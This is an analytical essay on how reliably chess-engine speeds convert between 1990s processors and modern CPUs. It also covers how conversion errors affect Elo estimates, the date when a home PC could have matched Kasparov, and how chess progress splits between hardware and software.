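The figure of 2,000 given earlier for the 33 MHz 486 is probably a mistake. It comes from a later post in hammerklavier's thread that restored some deleted screenshots and added labels. In the original post, hammerklavier gave 1,000 for the 33 MHz 486, without a screenshot. The post did include a screenshot next to the result of 2,000 for the AMD 5x86, a version of the 486 with four times the clock rate. Whoever labelled the screenshots probably mixed up the two chips.

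Even the corrected figures don't fit together well. A 486 does more per cycle than a 386, so it should be clearly faster at the same clock rate, but in these figures it matches the 386 at best. The AMD 5x86 and the Pentium have almost the same Dhrystone score (84.5 and 87.1 MIPS), yet the Pentium searched three to five times as many nodes. Part of that gap is due to the compiler. The AMD chip ran a version of Stockfish compiled for the 386, while the Pentium ran one compiled for the Pentium, which hammerklavier found much faster.

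The Pentium III figure looks high next to the Pentium's. It is 20 times hippke's figure for the Pentium 75, although the clock rate is only 6.7 times higher. Hyatt's engine Crafty did about 1.7 times as much work per cycle on a Pentium Pro, an early relative of the Pentium III, as on a Pentium. Combined with the difference in clock rate, that would suggest a ratio of 11. The Pentium III may have run a different version or a better build of Stockfish, or hammerklavier's build may have been slow on the Pentium. Until someone runs the same program on both processors, the Stockfish figures for the 1990s are uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

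### Forecasts from before the measurement

In October 2016, half a year before hammerklavier's success, several people tried to predict the result. In *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, a thread Vinvin started, MikeB scaled from Crafty. He recalled that it had searched 10,000 nodes a second in the mid-1990s on a machine four times as fast as the 486, and he put Crafty's current speed at 6 million nodes a second. A modern computer would then be 2,400 times as fast as the 486, and he guessed that Stockfish would manage perhaps 1,000 nodes a second on the older machine.

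Another contributor, bnemias, had run Stockfish 6 on a 150 MHz MIPS processor, which he considered very close to a 50 MHz 486 for chess. It searched 5,000 nodes a second, so he predicted 2,500 for a 25 MHz 486. By the same scaling, a 33 MHz 486 would search 3,300.

The measured value was 500 to 1,000. MikeB's forecast was right to within a factor of two, while bnemias's was too high by a factor of 3.3 to 6.6, although he started from a real Stockfish measurement. His weak point was assuming that the two processors were equivalent for chess. Against the mislabelled figure of 2,000, MikeB's forecast would be too low by a factor of two and bnemias's too high by a factor of only 1.7, so bnemias would wrongly appear to be the better forecaster.

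A third contributor, Steve Maughan, supported the estimate of 1,000 by recalling that two other engines searched about 1,000 nodes a second on his 16 MHz 386 in 1991. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because nodes from different engines aren't comparable.

hammerklavier made a comparison of his own in the same thread. He had run Stockfish at 6,000 nodes a second on what he called a 133 MHz Pentium II with its cache disabled, and thought this was similar to a 66 MHz 486 with its cache on. His later measurement of a 33 MHz 486 suggests about 2,000 nodes a second at 66 MHz, so this guess was also about three times too high.

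### The conversion

Few people have tested a Pentium 75 and a Ryzen 9 9950X with the same program, so most of the ratios below are based on a somewhat older modern chip and scaled up in proportion to maximum clock rate. For example, the ratio for a 4.0 GHz chip is multiplied by 5.7 / 4.0 = 1.43, because the 9950X runs at up to 5.7 GHz.

| Method | Pentium 75 | Modern core | Ratio | Scaled to 5.7 GHz |
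|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 75 MHz | 5,700 MHz | 76 | 76 |
| Dhrystone, old compiler | 87.1 | 11,978 (i7-4820K) | 138 | 201 |
| Dhrystone, 64-bit GCC | 87.1 | 23,607 (i7-4820K) | 271 | 396 |
| SPEC, 1989 programs | 84 | 17,826 (Xeon Gold 6354) | 213 | 338 |
| SPEC, chain of suites | 0.17 | 159 (2025 estimate) | 930 | 930 |
| Stockfish, nodes per second | 7,465 | 2,535,000 (i7-6700K) | 340 | 484 |
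| Crafty, nodes per second | 16,900 | 10,560,790 (EPYC 9554P) | 624 | 949 |
| Rebel, old file | – | – (i7-980X) | 128 | 203 |

The Dhrystone scores, in VAX MIPS, come from prog.world's *Dhrystone benchmark*. Its newest home computer processor is an i7-4820K at 3.9 GHz, which scored almost twice as high with a 64-bit version as with the old one. Turning off compiler optimisation on both machines would widen the range of ratios further, from 156 with the old compiler to 656 with GCC. The choice of compiler and settings can therefore change the ratio by a factor of four, even for one small program and one pair of chips.

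The first SPEC row links the Pentium to the 1989 programs that Henning ran on a 2021 Xeon. SPEC (1996) gives the Pentium 75 an integer score of 2.39 in the 1995 suite. CPU Shack's *200 MHZ Pentium Pro* (1995) lists a 133 MHz Pentium with 4.14 in the 1995 suite and 190.9 in the 1992 suite, so the Pentium 75 would have scored about

2.39 × 190.9 / 4.14 = 110

in the 1992 suite, which uses roughly the same scale as the 1989 one. But Henning's figure also covers scientific programs, and Pentiums were weaker at those. The 133 MHz model scored only 120.6 on them. Since six of the ten programs in the 1989 suite are scientific, a combined score for the Pentium 75 would be about 84. Henning's 17,826 is 213 times as high.

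The other SPEC row uses the conversion factors in *The SPEC Benchmarks*, which convert the Pentium's score of 2.39 to 0.17 in the 2006 suite. Preshing's Pentium 4 score and growth rate extend the estimate to 2012, and Jones's growth rates extend it to 2025. The resulting ratio is nearly three times the one from the 1989 programs. We would expect a larger ratio because the newer suites use larger programs, but this estimate also depends on more steps that could be wrong.

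The modern Stockfish figure is a single-thread measurement from rebel13.nl's *Computer Chess Benchmark List*, taken on an i7-6700K running at a steady 4.0 GHz. Contributors to the list run Stockfish 9 and must check that it has searched exactly 81,858,477 nodes. The Pentium ran Stockfish 6, so the programs compared are not quite identical.

Hyatt's figure of 30,000 nodes a second for Crafty on a 133 MHz Pentium scales to 16,900 at 75 MHz. Scaling by clock rate is reasonable here because the two Pentiums' SPEC scores differ by a factor of 1.73, close to the 1.77 ratio of their clock rates. The modern figure comes from OpenBenchmarking's *crafty-1.4.5run*, a 2024 test of Crafty 25.2 on a 64-core server. The page doesn't give the number of threads, but the speed is clearly that of one core, since a single core already reached 5 million nodes a second in 2010. The two versions of Crafty are about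 20 years apart, but Hyatt found in 2010 that the 1995 version and the then-latest one searched at almost the same speed on the same processor.

The Rebel row starts from Dailey's ratio of 107 between a 90 MHz Pentium and one core of an i7-980X. This is the only chess ratio in the table that comes from running the same program on both processors.

Excluding clock rate, the ratios range from 201 to 949, so the highest is 4.7 times the lowest, and their geometric mean is 421. Averaging the two Dhrystone rows together and the two SPEC rows together, so that each benchmark counts once, gives a mean of 430. With all rows kept separate and clock rate included, the mean falls to 340. At a ratio of 420, an engine that had three minutes for a move on the Pentium should get 0.43 seconds on the new core. The highest ratio gives 0.19 seconds and the lowest gives 0.90.

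### Figures to leave out

Comparing old and new Stockfish speeds from lists on the web could easily give a ratio above 10,000. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke gives 71,485,000 nodes a second for an AMD 5950X and 6,200 for the Pentium 75, a ratio of 11,500. But the AMD figure covers all 16 cores. Dividing by 16 gives about 4.5 million per core and reduces the ratio to 720.

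This may still be too high for one thread. The test may have run two threads on each core, and doing so raised the node rate of an older Xeon on rebel13.nl's list by 30%. If the 5950X gained as much, a single thread would search about 3.4 million nodes a second. Dividing that by the Pentium's bench result of 7,465 gives a ratio of 460, close to the 484 in the table before any allowance for clock rate.

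Comparing speeds from different versions of Stockfish can be just as misleading. OpenBenchmarking's *stockfish 17* gives the 9950X about 61 million nodes a second on all 16 cores, which is less than hippke's figure for the 5950X, a chip two generations older with the same number of cores. The newer chip's figure is lower because Stockfish 17 uses a neural network, while hippke was collecting speeds for Stockfish 8, which does not.

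More puzzlingly, one list gives 5,626 nodes a second for a 150 MHz Pentium, which would make it slower than the 75 MHz model. By Intel's ratings, the 150 MHz chip should be 1.7 times as fast as the 75 MHz one, so it should search between 10,500 and 12,700 nodes a second.

hammerklavier's cache experiment is a likely explanation. He said that he had entered his result of 6,000 nodes a second in an online list of chess benchmarks, and a chip with its cache disabled would explain why the speed is so low. The clock rate doesn't match exactly, since he wrote 133 MHz and not 150. A poorly suited build of Stockfish could also have caused it. Whatever the reason, the entry shouldn't be used to calibrate a normal Pentium.

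This entry also affected a comparison that hippke made in a forum comment. To check whether MIPS figures are good enough for converting chess speeds, he divided the Stockfish speeds of two processors by their MIPS ratings:

| Processor | Nodes per second | MIPS | Nodes per second per MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 1800 | 14,377,000 | 304,510 | 47 |
| Pentium 150 | 5,626 | 282 | 20 |

His comment swaps the two results, giving about 20 for the Ryzen and 47 for the Pentium. This was probably a slip in writing, because he concluded that old computers would run Stockfish somewhat worse than their MIPS suggest, which fits the correct order. He attributed the gap to memory and related advantages of the newer machine.

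The Ryzen searches 2.4 times as many nodes per MIPS as the Pentium 150, but most of that gap may come from the bad entry. If the Pentium 150 searches 10,500 to 12,700 nodes a second, it gets 37 to 45 per MIPS, and the gap shrinks to a factor of between 1.05 and 1.3. That doesn't make MIPS a good unit, because the Pentium 150's rating of 282 is also doubtful. The table on prog.world gives 181 for a 133 MHz Pentium and 189 for a 166 MHz one. At the same search speeds, a rating of about 185 would mean the Pentium 150 searches more nodes per MIPS than the Ryzen.

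hippke later decided that it is probably better to measure Stockfish's speed directly than to use MIPS or SPEC scores. He still allowed for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years, except around 2000 and 2021.

### Measurement error

Variation between runs on the same machine adds very little error. Three runs of Crafty on the server had a standard deviation of 0.54%. The standard deviation was 6–8% for Stockfish on all 16 cores of the 9950X, but averaging 14 or 15 runs reduced the uncertainty to about 2%.

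Tests by different people vary more. On rebel13.nl's list, an i7-5820K searched 1.72 million nodes a second and an i7-5960X searched 2.26 million, a gap of 31%. The two chips have the same core design, and we would expect a gap of perhaps 5–15% from their clock rates. Background programs, memory or settings may account for the rest.

Old figures quoted from memory or from a program still in development are much less reliable. In an early post about Crafty, Hyatt said it ran about half as fast on a 100 MHz Pentium as on a Sun workstation, where it searched 10,000 nodes a second at the start of a game and up to 25,000 in some endings. That implies 5,000 to 12,500 nodes a second on the Pentium. Scaling his later figure for a 133 MHz Pentium down to 100 MHz gives 22,600, which is 1.8 to 4.5 times as fast. Both figures may be right for their versions, because Hyatt was still optimising the program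 when he wrote the early post and expected its speed to increase substantially. Using the early figure in the table would have put Crafty's ratio at 1,700 or more.

Scaling modern chips by clock rate also introduces an error, because newer designs do more per cycle. Stockfish did about 19% more work per cycle on the i7-6700K of 2015 than on the i7-860 of 2009, if the older chip ran at its maximum clock rate. At the same pace, the nine years from 2015 to 2024 would add another 30%. Raising the five ratios from older chips (all but clock rate, the SPEC chain and Crafty) by 30% narrows the range to 261–949. The geometric mean rises to about 510, and all seven ratios are within a factor of two of it.

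The true correction may be larger for some programs. Each core of Hyatt's 2010 i7 searched 5 million nodes a second, and the EPYC core searched 10.6 million at a similar maximum clock rate. Some of this gain may come from a better compiler, and the i7's six cores were sharing memory and cache. Still, the gain suggests that using clock rate alone makes Rebel's ratio too low, and that the gap between Rebel and Crafty is smaller than in the table. The gap was a factor of 2.3 when Dailey and Hyatt compared processors of the same generation in 2010.

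### Real differences between programs

Some of the spread would remain even with perfect measurements, because programs speed up by different amounts, and how much they differ depends on the change in processor design. A 200 MHz Pentium has 2.67 times the clock rate of the 75 MHz model, but its overall score on SPEC's integer programs is 2.29 times as high (SPEC, 1996). The individual programs sped up by between 2.15 and 2.54 times, and the one that plays Go, the closest to a chess engine, gained the least. These two processors share the same basic design, and the choice of program changes the ratio between them by less than 20%.

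The choice of benchmark matters more when the processors have different designs. rebel13.nl compares an i7-860 with an i5-4690K from 2014. The newer chip scored 82% higher in PassMark, a general benchmark, but searched only 17% more Stockfish nodes. An i7-6700HQ from 2015 beat the i7-860 by 46% in PassMark but only 5% in Stockfish. Over these gaps of five or six years, PassMark overstated the newer chips' chess speed relative to the i7-860 by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6.

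Over the whole period from the Pentium 75, however, Crafty sped up more than most of the general benchmarks did. SPEC describes it as a program designed around 64-bit words, which don't suit the 32-bit Pentium. An engine's overall speedup must lie between the smallest and largest speedups for the kinds of work it does, so some of Crafty's work must have sped up by at least its overall figure of 949 times. Dhrystone evidently contains little work of that kind.

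A modern engine with a neural network probably gains even more. OpenBenchmarking's *pentium-ii-233* reports 14,324 nodes a second for Stockfish 15 on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The 9950X searches 61 million nodes a second, and its 3.8 million per core is 267 times the Pentium II's speed. The Pentium II is about 4.3 times as fast as a Pentium 75 on Dhrystone, so a 9950X core would search more than 1,100 times as many nodes a second as a Pentium 75.

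That estimate combines two versions of Stockfish and a whole-chip speed divided by 16, so it could easily be off by a factor of 1.5. But recent chips do seem especially good at running the network. In Vinvin's thread *AMD 9950x with Stockfish*, a contributor noted that one generation of AMD processors had made Stockfish 14.1 about 1.3 times as fast, while newer benchmarks showed a factor of about two. He suspected this was because recent versions have a larger network, which relies more on vector instructions.

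### Whether a factor of two holds

For an engine without a neural network, a factor of two is a reasonable but slightly optimistic estimate of the error. A single-core ratio between 420 and 510 is within about a factor of two of most of the chess measurements and the better general benchmarks. The error could be larger, since there are only seven ratios, all imperfect, and several share the same old machine or the same assumption about clock rates.

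For an engine that uses a neural network, the same central figure would probably be too low by more than a factor of two. The experimenter therefore needs to measure a separate ratio for that engine by running the same version on both machines.

Such a measurement would reduce the error to much less than a factor of two for any engine that runs on both computers. Repeated single-core runs agree to within about 1%, and even the discrepancies on a volunteer list are mostly a few tens of per cent. The uncertainty in the Stockfish and Crafty rows is larger because the old and new machines used different versions, builds and test positions. Someone with a working Pentium could keep all three the same.

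## Do errors of this size change what chess experiments show?

Even if the conversion between processors is off by a factor of four, better software has still cut the computing needed to play at the level of the 1995 champion to less than a tenth of what it was. Dates are less certain and can shift by up to about three years. Estimates of how much progress came from hardware versus software can change a lot, especially over short periods. In several experiments, however, the thinking time and the choice of rating list matter far more than the processors.

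### Two engines on one machine

The safest results come from experiments that need no conversion. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke ran Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021) on the same computer and gave the older version more time until the two played equally well. It needed 32 times as much (uncertainty range 30 to 35). Both times come from the same machine, so the ratio would still be 32 in any other unit of computing.

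Hippke tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less. When Christiano asked for a more direct check, hippke found that Stockfish 3 searching 10 million nodes per move equaled Stockfish 13 searching 375,000. The ratio is 27, which he rounded to 30, but he played only ten games.

The ratio of 32 applies to the computer he used. If its chip favoured Stockfish 13 by a factor of two, the ratio on an older processor would be 16; for a factor of four, it would be 8.

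Older engines give larger ratios. hippke found that Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, needed 21 seconds per move on his laptop against 0.026 for Stockfish 13, or 800 times as much time. A fourfold error would still leave a ratio of at least 200. But this ratio was measured on the laptop and isn't the gain on 1990s hardware. Even if the laptop were only 50 times as fast as a 90 MHz Pentium, Rebel 6 would need more than 17 minutes per move on the Pentium to do the same work.

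Kovaci ran a similar test in April 2026, described in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*. It gave Houdini 6, a leading engine from before neural networks, exactly 100 times as much time as Stockfish 18, with both running on one thread of an Intel i5-4570. Stockfish won by 65.5 to 34.5, a lead of about 111 Elo, so Houdini would need more than 100 times as much time to match it. Houdini did better with the same time advantage against 20 modern engines, and Kovaci reported a score of 50.6% after 400 games.

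The processor matters for Stockfish 18 because it uses a neural network. In the i9 tests, restricting the compiler to the basic instruction set slowed the neural-network version by a factor of 2.4 and the classical one by only about 1.1. If these engines slowed by the same factors, a result of 100 on the i5 would be about 46 on a chip without the newer instructions.

In an even more lopsided test, Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, played a version of Stockfish from April 2020, just before Stockfish added a neural network. Both ran on the same 2020 computer, and Fruit lost heavily despite having 1,000 times as much time. The result came up again in a forum debate about whether chess programs have improved or only computers have. Czub (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, suggested that an improvement which doesn't fit into 64 KB of program memory might really be hardware progress.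 A contributor called syzygy replied by citing the Fruit match, and estimated that a single core had become less than ten times as fast between 2005 and 2020. Even if the software gain were four times smaller and the hardware gain four times larger, the software gain would still be larger, at 250 times compared with 40.

Another contributor, Christopher Whittington, objected that much of the new software depends on large memories and fast search, and that nobody could have written it before. syzygy replied that his own computer had 2 GB in 2005, and that 512 MB would be plenty for the 2020 Stockfish in such fast games. He agreed that hardware had helped in another way, by letting programmers play enough fast games to test every change. That supports Whittington's point about how the progress happened, but it doesn't change the match result.

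In December 2021, Christiano reported much smaller gains for software. Using hippke's graphs, he concluded that modern software would have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used. He chose Stockfish 8, a version without a neural network, to leave out the effect of computing used during development. An error of a factor of two in either direction would put the gain between 25 and 100 times, and an error of a factor of four would put it between 12.5 and 200 times.

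Christiano's figure for 21 years of progress is a factor of 50, while the Fruit experiment gave more than 1,000 for 15 years. Errors of a factor of four in both results, in opposite directions, would account for a factor of only 16, and the results differ by more than 20. The engines differ, but so does the level of play. Christiano's figure is for the strength of a 1995 champion, whereas Fruit had to match a 2020 engine and was given a thousandfold increase in time to do it, and older engines make poor use of such increases.

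### What a conversion error costs in Elo

When an experimenter runs only the new engine and slows it down to imitate an old computer, the conversion determines how strong it appears. hippke's measurements in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* make it possible to work out the effect. These are the ratings he found for Stockfish 8 as he repeatedly halved its thinking time:

| Thousand nodes per move | Elo | Loss from the last halving |
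|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | – |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

The curve needs no conversion between processors because a node count is the same on all of them. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) uses this property by giving Stockfish 19 exactly 3,000 nodes per move. Error arises when someone decides which row corresponds to a 1995 PC.

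To see how much it matters, we can take three rows and move up or down by one or two halvings:

| True nodes per move | Elo | Off by two | Off by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 3240 to 3288 | 3205 to 3302 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 2977 to 3097 | 2802 to 3205 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 2238 to 2716 | 1903 to 2802 |

At 4.4 million nodes per move, a fourfold error in converting computing work between processors changes the rating by at most 63 points. But a twofold error changes it by 200 to 280 points at 17,000 nodes per move. Accurate conversion therefore matters most for the slowest computers, where it is also most difficult.

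The Elo loss measured for each halving is imprecise. hippke played about 100 games for each of the first halvings and 1,000 for each of the later ones. If half the games were draws, the standard error over 100 games would be about 25 Elo, which is larger than the first two losses in the table. The losses at the bottom of the table are too large to be noise, but they don't change steadily from one halving to the next.

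Games between versions of one engine also exaggerate differences in strength. In the Stockfish team's tests, version 13 was 631 Elo above version 3, but hippke found a gap of only 379 Elo in a rating list that includes many other engines. If the same holds for slowed-down copies, the table overstates how much strength they would lose against other opponents.

Other estimates of the gain from doubling the computing differ widely:

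- *The new chess world champion* (2014) gives about 30 Elo, down from 50 ten years earlier.
- The Deep Blue team expected 200 Elo from a tenfold increase, as Thompson and colleagues recount, which is 60 per doubling.
- The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to chess programs gives 73.
- *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula for Stockfish that implies 99.

Some of the variation is real, because the Elo gain per doubling depends on the engine and on how long it already searches. In the data hippke added for Houdini 3, the gain fell below 70 Elo only above 4 million nodes per move, compared with around 1 million for Stockfish 8.

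The choice of figure matters a great deal when someone infers a saving in computing from ratings alone. *Estimating Idea Production* calculates the saving as

saving = e^(Elo gain / 143).

For Stockfish 3 and 13, the 379 points from the rating list give a factor of 14, and the 631 points from the team's own tests give 83. A direct test by hippke gave 32. Both estimates differ from that result by more than a factor of two, even though no old processor was involved.

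*Estimating Idea Production* also finds that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year. At 73 Elo per doubling instead of 99, the same ratings would imply growth of about 81% a year.

### When could a home computer have beaten Kasparov?

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020), hippke tried to find the earliest home computer on which a modern engine would have matched Garry Kasparov. He simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slowed-down copies of it and a series of older engines. He then used old benchmark results to convert the speeds into MIPS and the MIPS into calendar years.

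The experimenter took 2850 Elo as Kasparov's level, and Stockfish 8 fell to that level at 68 MIPS. This is about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994, which reaches 70 MIPS. He estimated the error in the amount of computing at perhaps 20%, and certainly under 50%, with up to two more years of uncertainty in the dates. He concluded that modern software was ahead by slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing.

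A twofold error would put the threshold between 34 and 136 MIPS, and a fourfold error between 17 and 272. Moravec's figures for personal computers in the 1990s rise by a factor of 1.8 a year, and Preshing's by 1.5. At those rates, a twofold error moves the date by 1.2 to 1.7 years, and a fourfold error by 2.4 to 3.3 years. A fourfold error would still leave a 25-fold lead in computing, even at the low end of hippke's range, which is a factor of 100.

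In July 2021 hippke replaced MIPS with Stockfish speeds measured on old PCs, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC engines had reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so the lead was now about ten years. He described the lead in his earlier version as more like 15 years, although the 2020 post had said slightly more than ten. At the growth rates above, the three-year change corresponds to a factor of 3.5 to 5.8 in computing. His first estimate of the error, under 50%, was evidently much too small, and he now allowed for "a factor of a few" in some years. Thompson and colleagues still cited the 1994 result in 2022.

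But the 1997 date depends more on the time allowed per move than on the processor. Interpolating in hippke's table suggests that Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes per move to reach a rating of 2850. At the speeds he collected, a 75 MHz Pentium searches that many in 13 seconds and a 33 MHz 386 in 83 seconds. Both are well within the three minutes of a typical tournament move, so a PC from 1989 should have been fast enough.

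For 1997 to be the right year, the computer would have to move in about three seconds. A 1997 machine would search about 28,000 nodes a second, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between hippke's figures for 1995 and 1999, so it would search 83,000 nodes in about three seconds. Three minutes is 60 times as long, a difference far larger than any plausible error in comparing the processors.

The ratings in his table should probably also be 20 to 100 points lower, because he made a mistake with the time control. Lowering them by 100 points raises the requirement to about 123,000 nodes. The 386 would then need two minutes per move, and the Pentium 20 seconds.

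*My Stockfish Setup!!! 486 dx 75mhz Video!* (hammerklavier, 2023) provides a check on these figures from a real 486, a 75 MHz model with 12 MB of memory that ran Stockfish 6 at about 1,000 nodes a second. A 100 MHz model should reach about 1,300 nodes a second, or 240,000 nodes in three minutes, which gives a rating of about 3020 in hippke's table. If this speed were twice the true figure, the rating would be about 2945, and if it were four times the true figure, about 2785. If the ratings were also 100 points lower, the 486 would still match Kasparov with a twofold error in speed, but not with a fourfold error.

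The Pentium has a larger margin, searching 1.1 million nodes in three minutes, nine times the higher requirement. In hammerklavier's earlier thread, Vinvin gave a less favourable estimate, expecting Stockfish 11 to reach only 2900 to 2950 on a 75 MHz Pentium. He started from a rating of 3035 at 20,000 nodes a second, which implies a loss of 49 to 78 points each time the speed halves. A factor-of-two error would lower his estimate to between 2820 and 2900, still close to Kasparov's level.

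All these ratings assume that 2850 on a list of computer games means the same as 2850 among people. A contributor called EvilNalu avoided most of this problem in a newer experiment, published as Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025). He started with Fritz Bahrain, an engine that drew a match with world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and ran it at about the same speed as in that match. He took this as 2800-level play. Because Fritz couldn't play with unequal times, he replaced it with Stockfish 1.0, which performed about 50 Elo better.

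Its opponent was Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer that searched only about 1,600 nodes a second after he had slowed it down. That was still too fast, so he also gave Stockfish a thirtieth of the other engine's time, to imitate a computer searching about 50 nodes a second in a long game. In 100 games, Stockfish scored 36 points, a performance rating of about 2750. With twice as much time, it scored 59.5, a performance rating of about 2900.

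Only the last step, matching the result to an old computer, needs a conversion. EvilNalu started from a reported speed of 1,000 nodes per second for Stockfish 6 on a 386. On his own machines, Stockfish 17.1 searches about 35% as many nodes per second as Stockfish 6, which gives 350 on the 386. If that figure is too high by a factor of two, the 386 searches 175 nodes per second, still above the speed at which he measured a rating of 2900. If it is too high by a factor of four, the 386 searches about 87, and the rating is about 2870.

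By this test, a processor from 1989 was fast enough for modern software to play at Kasparov's level, and a fourfold error wouldn't change that. But EvilNalu doubted whether Stockfish 17.1 could run on such old hardware. He suggested that a 286, the generation before the 386, might reach 100 nodes a second, then ruled out the 286 because it is a 16-bit processor with far too little memory for the neural network.

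### Hardware's share of the progress

Experimenters often want to divide the total gain in Elo between hardware and software. If S is the gain from software on fixed hardware, g is the gain per doubling of computing and R is the hardware speed ratio, then

software's share = S / (S + g × log₂ R).

This formula assumes that g is constant and that the two gains can be added. Because R appears only as a logarithm, doubling it adds just one g to the total.

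Hyatt's 2010 experiment with Crafty is a good case for testing the effect. In interim results, the newest version stood 377 Elo above one from the mid-1990s on the same hardware. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, read the experiment as one third software and two thirds hardware, assuming a thousandfold speedup and 80 Elo per doubling. With the interim figure of 377, software's share varies as follows:

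| Hardware speed ratio | 80 Elo per doubling | 60 Elo per doubling | 30 Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 37% | 44% | 61% |
| 500 | 34% | 41% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 39% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 36% | 53% |
| 4,000 | 28% | 34% | 51% |

A fourfold error in the hardware estimate would move VandeWettering's one third to between 28% and 37%. Using 30 Elo per doubling instead of 80 makes software the larger contributor in every row.

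Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in six fields used a similar method for chess. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she estimated the return from a hardware doubling and credited software with all the improvement that Moore's law didn't explain. Across the six fields, she found that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, which would make software's share of the combined gains a third to a half. The table's range for chess is at least as wide.

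The share of progress attributed to hardware is much more sensitive to errors over short periods. hippke estimated that computers became eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021, and found that eight times as much computing gained Stockfish 3 189 Elo. That is 50% of the 379-point gap in the rating list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the team's own tests. At the same 63 Elo per doubling, a hardware ratio of 2 would close 17% of the rating-list gap, a ratio of 4 would close 33%, and a ratio of 16 would close 66%. A ratio of 32 would close all of it, because Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much time to draw level.

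A fourfold error in either direction can make hardware seem almost irrelevant or the whole explanation. Such an error is quite possible, because the ratio of 8 counts all the cores, and the ratio for a single core is only about 2. The estimate that allows for losses in parallel search is 5.3, which puts hardware's share at about 40%.

The 189 Elo gain and the 32-fold increase in computing also probably can't both be right for the same conditions. If the first three doublings gained 189 Elo, the last two, from 8 to 32 times the computing, must have gained another 190 to close the smaller gap, or 442 to close the larger one. Later doublings normally gain less than earlier ones.

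hippke's longer comparison has a more serious problem. He played 1,911 games between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 on a server, with one thread for each engine. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which he converted to a gap of 941 Elo, give or take 63. Subtracting this from Stockfish's rating of 3630 gave Rebel 2689 on modern hardware, compared with 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Of the total gap of 1,215 Elo, he therefore credited 274, or 23%, to about 200 times more computing, and the other 77% to software.

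Rebel had far less than 200 times as much computing as before. The time control of 60 seconds per 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move allows an average of 2.1 seconds per move. At 1.5 million nodes a second on one thread, Stockfish had about 3.2 million nodes per move, not the 17.5 million that hippke gives. For Rebel, Dailey's measured speed ratio of 107 is a better guide, and it makes 2.1 seconds equivalent to 225 seconds on a 90 MHz Pentium. If the Pentium's rating came from games at about three minutes per move, Rebel had only 1.25 times as much computing as before. Even if Dailey's ratio were four times too low, Rebel would have had only five times as much.

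A quarter more computing can't explain a gain of 274 Elo. Much of the gain may come from subtracting ratings from different lists. The old Rebel rating is from the Swedish list, where Stockfish 13 stood at 3544, not 3630. Using that list for both engines reduces Rebel's gain to 188 Elo. Differences of nearly 1,000 points are also hard to measure, since a few more draws would change the result noticeably. The 23% should therefore not count as an estimate of what 25 years of hardware contributed.

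hippke himself warned against a fixed percentage. Because of diminishing returns, he expected hardware's share to fall as the period gets longer, from about half over ten years to 22% over 25. But his figure for 25 years comes from the Rebel match.

Christiano compared factors of computing instead of Elo. He put the hardware gain for winning the 1995 championship at "way more than 1000x" and the software gain at 50x, and concluded that software had been several times less important. His hardware figure is about spending, so it can include extra cores and lower prices. By the previous section's estimates, one current core is about 350 times as fast as a 90 MHz Pentium, and a 16-core chip at 60% parallel efficiency would be about 3,400 times as fast.

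On one core, the hardware factor is still larger than the software factor if both are adjusted twofold in software's favour (175 against 100), but not if both are adjusted fourfold (88 against 200). With all 16 cores, the hardware factor is larger even after the fourfold adjustment (840 against 200).

Christiano added that the order reverses when the target is the 2015 level of play instead of the 1995 level. He thought software mattered far more in that case, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". The Fruit match is consistent with his view, since a thousandfold increase in time was not enough.
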